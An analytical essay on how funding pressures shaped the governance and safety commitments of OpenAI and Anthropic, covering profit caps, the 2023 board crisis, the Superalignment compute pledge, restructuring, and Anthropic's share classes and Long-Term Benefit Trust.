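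The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $1 million could return no more than $100 million (Fortune, 2024). If a $1 million stake would otherwise have paid $150 million, the nonprofit would have received the $50 million above the cap. An investor who made 20 times their money, an excellent result in venture capital, would have given up nothing. The cap therefore protected the public's share only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

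Later investors accepted lower caps. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported that it was not part of the first round, so Ebrahim is probably wrong that Microsoft's cap was also 100 times. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, explains that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor and that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and is about six times as high after ten. OpenAI loosened the limit before it was likely to cost investors anything, which is consistent with a safeguard giving way to commercial interests, although who asked for the change is not public.

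The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that OpenAI's charter came before their financial returns. The key terms appeared in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

In March 2019 OpenAI said it would focus on research rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). Four months later it named Microsoft its preferred partner for selling technology developed before AGI. This change of plan came with an investment. Brockman saw no contradiction, because OpenAI could refuse to license anything and would use the income to fund its mission. OpenAI did need the income, but it now also had a partner that expected products.

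### What the board could do in November 2023

By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but the nonprofit's board still had the final say. Under its bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. They could also dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and neither investors nor employees could vote the directors out.

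Three directors had left earlier that year, and six remained. Altman and Brockman held two of the seats. The others belonged to Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

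On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then resigned from the company. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples.

The board had the legal power to do all this. But it also needed the staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, and it had not secured either.

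### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

Many employees were about to sell some of their shares. The Information reported that investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock at an $86 billion valuation. Split equally among the roughly 770 employees, that would have been about $1.3 million each, but the true average was lower because former staff and early investors could sell too. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price.

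Microsoft and Thrive pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, while the board looked for alternatives. It discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, and having Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger fitted OpenAI's stated principles, since the company had said in 2019 that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive.

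Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees," they wrote, in the version quoted by Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. More than 500 people had signed when Fox Business obtained the letter, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700. The Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever also signed and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

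Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign credible. An employee who resigns alone risks their salary and leaves their colleagues' work behind, but these employees could move together, under the same leader, to a company with ample computing power. If they had left, the board would have kept a legal entity with valuable models but almost no staff.

The share sale gave staff a strong financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. It gave them less reason to move to Microsoft, because Fortune (2023) considered the deal "as good as dead" without him. If money was their main motive, they were threatening a move that would have lost them a lot of it. The employees also accused the board of incompetence and of failing to explain itself. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity and had wanted to save the company. Legal writers who call such employees superstakeholders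 emphasise the money, but nobody has shown how far money, rather than loyalty or anger, motivated the people who signed.

During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her position was defensible, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three of the four remaining directors could have refused to give in. But they would then have had to explain how OpenAI served humanity without its staff, while its former researchers built the same technology at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them.

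Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. The share sale went ahead. Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat, which it later gave up.

### Competing accounts of the dismissal

There is little evidence that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous product, which would have made the episode a direct contest between safety and profit. Early news reports linked the dismissal to Q*, a secret project on mathematical reasoning that had alarmed some staff, but Shear denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the cause. Other reporters described a dispute over how fast Altman was commercialising the technology, which reached a crisis at a developer conference that month.

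The directors themselves talked mainly about trust. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She had said in 2024 that he did not tell the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, did not tell it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and misinformed it about the company's formal safety processes. On her account, the directors could not rely on what he told them about safety, among other subjects.

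In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the evidence came from Murati. One allegation concerned what Altman had told her about putting a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, through OpenAI's safety review. Sutskever did not check her account with the lawyer involved, and he testified that he did not know whether the model went through the review. He also said the board had rushed Altman's removal because its members lacked experience. His testimony is stronger evidence that senior staff distrusted Altman than that any particular accusation was true.

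Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI's new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the company announced that the firm had concluded his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published no full report, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

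According to most of these accounts, the directors felt unable to oversee Altman, which is a serious problem for a board whose main job is to keep a company to its mission. But the accounts do not show the board choosing safety over a specific commercial gain, so the episode is much better evidence about whether a nonprofit board can remove a popular chief executive than about whether it can stop an unsafe product.

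### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, a commitment that outsiders could in principle measure.

This was a smaller promise than 20% of all OpenAI's computing. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year on average, however much it bought later. If it was using 200 units a year by the end, the team's five would have been 2.5% of the total.

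OpenAI apparently did not deliver even this. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected its requests for processors. The four years had barely begun, but Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and moved its work into other research groups. No public figures show how much computing the team received.

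Leike criticized OpenAI unusually directly when he left, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Others gave different reasons. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support.

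Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the equity of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it after it became public. Former staff who stayed silent before then may have been protecting their equity, so their silence is weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

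Reports that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024 also trace back to Kokotajlo. He told Fortune that August that the number of people working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That 47% drop covers only one kind of safety work and leaves out, for example, many of the people who test products for everyday misuse. It is an informed estimate, because Kokotajlo had left months earlier and was partly relying on what he heard from others. There is also no figure for normal turnover to compare it with.

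The Superalignment episode comes closer than anything else at OpenAI to showing that commercial growth reduced safety work. Processors given to the team could not be used to train or run products, and demand for processors for both purposes had soared after ChatGPT. But the pressure could just as easily have come from customers and competitors as from investors, and no published document shows an investor asking OpenAI to cut the team's share of processors.

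### Investment that would turn into debt

Investors used a clause in their $6.6 billion investment of late 2024 to put pressure on OpenAI's structure. The clause would turn the investment into debt if OpenAI kept its capped-profit structure. The board could still refuse to change it, but OpenAI would then have had to repay billions of dollars while still spending more than it earned.

The investors may not have had to push very hard. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discussed reports of a planned conversion before the round closed, and they described the round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted to put in more than OpenAI was asking for. OpenAI could therefore probably have bargained over the condition. Altman and his colleagues may have accepted it because they wanted to convert anyway, in which case the debt clause mostly made it harder for them to change their minds.

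In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Both attorneys general approved the revised plan that October.

| | Nonprofit, 2015 | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, 2025 |
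|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for the change | – | Donations could not pay for computing power | Investors wanted uncapped shares |
| Investors' return | None | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything | Whatever exceeded the caps | 26% of the shares |
| Who chooses the business's directors | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board ran the company | The nonprofit's board |

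The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation gave up its claim to profits above the investors' caps in return for a share of all profits. As a simplified example that ignores later share sales, if the caps had totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI became worth $800 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old terms but would hold $208 billion under the new ones. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and would hold $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The old terms are better for the foundation if the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The exchange therefore costs the public most if AI makes OpenAI's owners extremely rich, which is the case the cap was designed for.

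Ebrahim concludes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses ownership with voting control. The foundation appoints every director of the business, whatever its share of the stock. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware. The round did not change who appoints the board, though it alone cut a 26% stake to about 22% if the valuation includes the new money.

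### What the attorneys general required

Under the agreement with the attorneys general, a safety and security committee of the foundation's board can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a product's release. The agreement also requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual balancing duty in a public benefit corporation. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

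Ebrahim doubts that these conditions will work because, when he wrote, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Delaware tried to limit the overlap by giving the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the head of the safety committee, who were not on the company's board. Two directors can raise concerns but are too few to outvote the others. The committee's power to halt a release is formally stronger than any power the 2023 board had, short of dismissing the chief executive. There is no public record of the committee using it to stop a major launch.

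Ebrahim also objects that OpenAI's mission no longer mentions safety. Its tax filing for 2022 gave its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". He takes this as an explicit sign that profit now ranks above safety, and notes that OpenAI has disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

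However, the new sentence is older than he suggests. OpenAI used almost identical words in March 2019, when it added that it would pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The company seems to have replaced one old wording with another, so the change is poor evidence of a sudden shift in priorities. It may still have legal consequences. If directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, a mission that doesn't mention safety gives them more room to argue that a risky release benefits humanity overall.

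Regulators could have asked for more. When the Californian health insurer Health Net converted from a nonprofit in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation. But the attorneys general restored the nonprofit's control of OpenAI after the company proposed to end it, which neither the investors nor OpenAI's board had done.

### OpenAI's case for raising the money

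OpenAI defends itself much as Anthropic does, arguing that safety research needs frontier models and that no charity could pay for them. The figures support the second claim. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 300 times what Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025. Altman also argued in court that the company had created "this extremely large charity". If the charity holds about 22% of OpenAI, its stake would be worth roughly $190 billion at the March valuation.

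McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that one lab's caution achieves little if profit-seeking rivals carry on, and that those rivals can raise more money and hire away its engineers. If OpenAI had stayed small, it might have had excellent governance but no influence over the technology.

This argument justifies the 2019 change better than the 2025 one. The capped-profit company had already attracted more than $13 billion from Microsoft, so the caps had not kept large investors away. OpenAI did raise far more after removing them, including $41 billion from SoftBank. But a need for capital does not explain why the Superalignment team, which worked on safety, was short of processors when the company had more of them than almost anyone.

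OpenAI's ambition is also hard to blame on investors. By its own account, the lab decided to scale up faster and then looked for a structure that would let it raise the money. ChatGPT's unexpected success and competition from Google and Anthropic would have pushed almost any owner towards products, and Altman's way of running the company may have mattered as much as its funding. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed had it stayed a nonprofit, so these causes can't be separated with much confidence. The effect of funding on control of the company is much clearer than its effect on safety work. Each change of structure followed a need for money, and the need to keep the support of staff and Microsoft overrode the board's legal authority.

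### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Musk, who now ran a competing AI company, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the original nonprofit. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment could have produced the first ruling on whether OpenAI's path since 2019 was lawful. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

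The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact. Future donors to a safety start-up can learn from the timing of the suit. Musk left the board in 2018, the for-profit company began in 2019, and the three-year deadline had passed by the time he sued.

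The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public, but OpenAI postponed the sale. Altman said in September 2026 that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast. Altman added that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public.

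A delay had been under discussion well before that resignation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that too few investors were interested in a private funding round, so OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes gives no source for these figures.

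Altman may have been sincere about safety, but the commercial reasons for waiting came first and would have been enough by themselves. Postponing a share sale also does not slow model development. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is still looking for private investors.

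## Anthropic: who controls the company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before the listing, its seven founders arranged the voting rights so that new shareholders could not outvote them, which lets the founders win almost any shareholder vote. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board, so the founders can still lose a vote of the directors.

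### The company's purpose and its five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance profit against a purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The original wording in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Both versions commit Anthropic to building advanced AI. A director could cite the word "responsible" to argue for delaying a model, but would find little support in the stated purpose for ending model development.

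The prospectus, which Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, divides the company's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic investors such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
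| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only "certain limited matters" | No |

The general vote covers whatever the voting shareholders decide together, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. If every Class A shareholder opposed the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more Class A shares does not change this, so the founders avoid the dilution through which most founders lose their majority. When Amazon or Google sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares, but this only divides the 49.9% among more shareholders.

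Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four members can direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote but own a much smaller share of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A public benefit fund that Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or about 5% of the company. Those figures imply that there are roughly 17 billion shares in total and that the founders together own about 10% of them. The founders have pledged to give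 away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their stake to about 2% without changing their share of the vote.

This control is new. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before they prepared for the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Private investors also lost the right to fill a board seat. Until the share sale, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, as the forum user loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Under earlier charters, certain decisions listed in a secret agreement needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so four directors elected by the trust could not have approved those decisions alone.

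Under the new structure, Class F and Class A shareholders vote together on that seat, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report on a draft prospectus. In practice, the founders now fill it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. The directors of an ordinary PBC answer only to its stockholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions would reach far beyond the company. Anthropic therefore let five trustees who could not profit from those decisions elect some of the directors.

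Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the trust shares the weakness that McDonnell and Rozenshtein saw in nonprofit boards. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Those who can enforce the agreement are largely the people whose interests the trustees are supposed to weigh against everyone else's.

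At first the trust could elect only a minority of the board. Its share of the seats grew in stages and was due to reach a majority by 2027. It can now elect four of the seven directors. The trust would keep its majority if the board added seats, because the prospectus reserves a majority of all authorised seats for directors the trust elects.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and elect and remove directors, but they cannot order anyone to delay a model. The directors they elect do not have to follow their advice either, since directors owe their duties to the company. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), nevertheless described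 the trust as able to block important decisions. The difference may come from a rule that, before the share sale, required Anthropic to warn the trust in advance of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes that this gave the trustees time to stop such a step through their directors.

### If the trust's directors want to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in a lot of revenue. The four directors elected by the trust want two more months of testing. The Amodeis and the third director elected by the founders' votes want to release it now. The board votes four to three for the delay. Dario Amodei has to carry out that decision, and the same majority could dismiss him if he refused.

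The founders' 50.1% gives them little control over when to release a product, because shareholders do not make that decision and the founders cannot vote on the trust's four seats. To change the decision, they would have to change one director's mind, persuade the trustees to replace a director, or abolish the trust.

To judge a model, Anthropic's directors would depend on the founders for much of their information and on the founders' staff for testing. The founders could also make a board decision hard to carry out, much as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 by threatening to leave. If the directors dismissed Amodei, the other six founders and many employees might leave with him.

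Anthropic's trust would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board in one respect. OpenAI had no separate body to appoint new directors, so when its directors agreed to resign, they had to negotiate over who would replace them. If staff forced four of Anthropic's directors to resign, the trustees would still be in office and could elect four more people with the same views, so the founders would gain time but not control of those seats.

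The structure is much less useful if the founders are the cautious side. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders' 50.1% protects their caution from shareholders but not from the trust, whose directors could outvote Amodei and eventually replace him if they thought he was being too careful.

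### If a trust seat is empty and the board is tied

The trust has a majority of one seat, so it loses that majority whenever one of its four seats is empty. This happened in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had elected, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left it with three directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Amodeis and Razavi held the other three seats.

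If those six people had split three to three over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei would have decided, so one resignation had moved the deciding vote from the trust to the founders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Owning Anthropic shares would probably not have disqualified him, because under Delaware's PBC law a director's stock does not by itself create a conflict when the board balances profit against the mission.

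It is unclear whether the tie-break survived the share sale. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the sale, and neither Reuters nor NPR mentions the rule in describing the new structure. Without it, a proposal normally fails on a tied vote. A proposal to delay the model would then fail, and the executives could release it. If the release itself needed the board's approval, however, a tie would block it. A tie would probably favor the founders in either case, since they run the company and can usually act until the board tells them to stop.

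The trustees can restore their majority at any time by filling the empty seat. In 2026 they left it empty for months and had no majority during that time.

### Who can abolish the trust

Changes to the rules for amending the trust have moved power from investors to the founders. In 2023 a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust defended this rule in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees. Critics saw the rule as a way for investors to overrule a body that was supposed to be independent of them.

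Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, called the investors' power a "kill switch" in a paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June. He thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's and that this power was the key difference between them. A company can raise money more easily if its investors can escape trustees who behave badly, but people who worry that investors will override safety would see the same power as a defect.

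The charter in force before the share sale gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. It allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and loops inferred that any way of abolishing the trust without its consent had to be in that document. The trust's terms were still secret on 22 October, four days before the company filed its prospectus.

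In an article published after the share sale, NPR draws on an amended prospectus to give the most specific account of the current rule. Dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, but not the trustees' agreement.

Other accounts give employees a larger role. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would receive special stock to break ties on some corporate issues. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic says only that this stock, Class E, votes on limited matters.

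Who can abolish the trust depends on which votes count towards the majority that NPR describes:

- If the Class F share counts, the founders already have 50.1% and need nobody else. The shareholder vote would then be a formality.
- If only Class A shares count, the founders and employees would probably need outside investors as well. NPR's figures suggest that employees own about a sixth of the company, which gives them and the founders roughly a quarter of it together.
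- If employees vote separately through Class E, the founders need a majority of their own staff and may not need outside investors at all.

Mowshowitz's conclusion fits best with a separate employee vote, while NPR's wording fits better with a vote of Class A shareholders. The public accounts do not settle which is right, but they agree that outside shareholders cannot abolish the trust unless the founders join them. Under NPR's version, a single founder can block its abolition.

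Investors who dislike the trust are therefore in a weaker position than they were in 2023. The founders may be in a stronger position, because they once needed a supermajority of stockholders to remove the trust and may now need only a simple majority if all seven founders agree.

NPR describes how to dissolve the trust but not how to amend it, and the requirements may differ. An amendment could do as much damage as dissolution. For example, if it reduced the trust's seats from four to three, the trust would still exist but could no longer outvote the founders' directors.

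### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share disappears if Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The draft prospectus that Reuters saw also counted the founders' successors. If that provision survived, and the founders can choose their successors, the share could outlast all seven founders.

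As founders leave, fewer people are needed to direct 50.1% of the general vote. With seven members, a majority is four. If three remained, any two of them could direct that share.

A majority of the remaining founders may also fail to agree. If six members split three to three, the Class F votes would generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A board candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would also receive 60% of the Class F votes and win. A lasting disagreement among the founders would let public shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

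Public shareholders would also gain that power once the share had disappeared, but they could use it only slowly. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used this arrangement widely to resist hostile takeovers, because a bidder can replace only about a third of the directors each year. The trust would keep its majority, since the Class T share has no expiry date. If that share passed to someone who did not support Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

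The rule for dissolving the trust, as NPR describes it, requires all seven founders to agree, so it cannot apply literally after one of them has died. Who later takes over the founders' role in that decision will matter a great deal, because by then the trust will be the main check on the shareholders.

### Does the structure protect safety?

Anthropic presents the arrangement as protection for its mission. In the prospectus it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it warns investors that its governance may lead to decisions that hurt its financial results. The structure is about as strong a defence against shareholder votes as a listed company can have. Public investors cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes, and Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares.

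Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back an advanced model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Both groups own a great deal of Anthropic stock, so a costly delay would reduce their wealth. He also expects the share price to fall when cautious decisions cost the company money, which would give investors a reason to press for change even though they cannot win a vote.

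Such an alliance would need all seven founders to agree, so a single founder who sided with the trustees could stop it. But the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and some have known each other for more than a decade, so they are less likely to split than seven unconnected shareholders. They have pledged to give away most of their shares, which weakens the financial motive, but each would still keep a fifth of a very large fortune.

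Timing also helps the trustees. A listed company must usually give its shareholders notice of a vote, so a two-month delay might end before the founders could organise one. The founders would also have to explain in public why they were abolishing a safeguard during an argument about safety. But a credible threat to abolish it might make the trustees back down privately, without anyone outside the company knowing.

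Tallarita therefore seems right about what the founders could do, but the criticism is a forecast. Nobody has reported that the founders or employees have tried to organise against the trust.

A different objection concerns who the trustees are. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October 2026 it had four members and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
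- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security.

Anthropic says the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four trustees became known for work in it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was one of the first five trustees and left in April 2024. The three directors the trust had elected by October 2026 also come from other fields, although Narasimhan runs a drug company, which must test its products before selling them. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

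The trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge their performance, and experience of running institutions helps with that. Shah and Bernanke may also find it easier than a young researcher would to stand up to a famous chief executive. But in a dispute over a model, Anthropic's own researchers would supply most of the evidence. Trustees and directors who cannot assess it themselves would have to trust the people they are supposed to check or find outside experts.

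The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the usual rule that independent directors must handle nominations. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The trust still makes the final choice for its four seats.

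### What the trust has done so far

The trust's known actions are almost all appointments. It put Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan on the board, and loops inferred by elimination that it also elected Liddell. The trustees have often been slow to act. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized the trust in 2024 for not replacing two trustees, one of whom had left the previous December, or filling a vacant board seat.

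Because of these delays, the trust has hardly ever had the majority it is known for. Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026 and Kreps left in May, so before October, four trust-elected directors can have served together for at most about seven weeks.

The trust's membership has also changed quickly. Only one of the first five trustees, Shah, remains. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had become a trustee, but he had left by October. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, less than a week before the company filed its prospectus (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Half of the trustees in October had therefore served for less than five months.

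There is no public record of the trust removing a director, or of the directors it appointed outvoting the founders over the release of a model. Those directors may have influenced decisions in private. Anthropic does not publish its board's votes, and a chief executive who expects to lose a vote may back down before it is held.

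## Anthropic: safety commitments as money and staff grew

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, nine months before a share sale that valued it at more than $1 trillion. Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model to work on safety. Its written commitments had weakened as it grew, but it was still making some expensive safety decisions.

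### How the money and staff grew

Some of Anthropic's first investors were already donors to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021. The next year FTX supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, mainly to financial investors.

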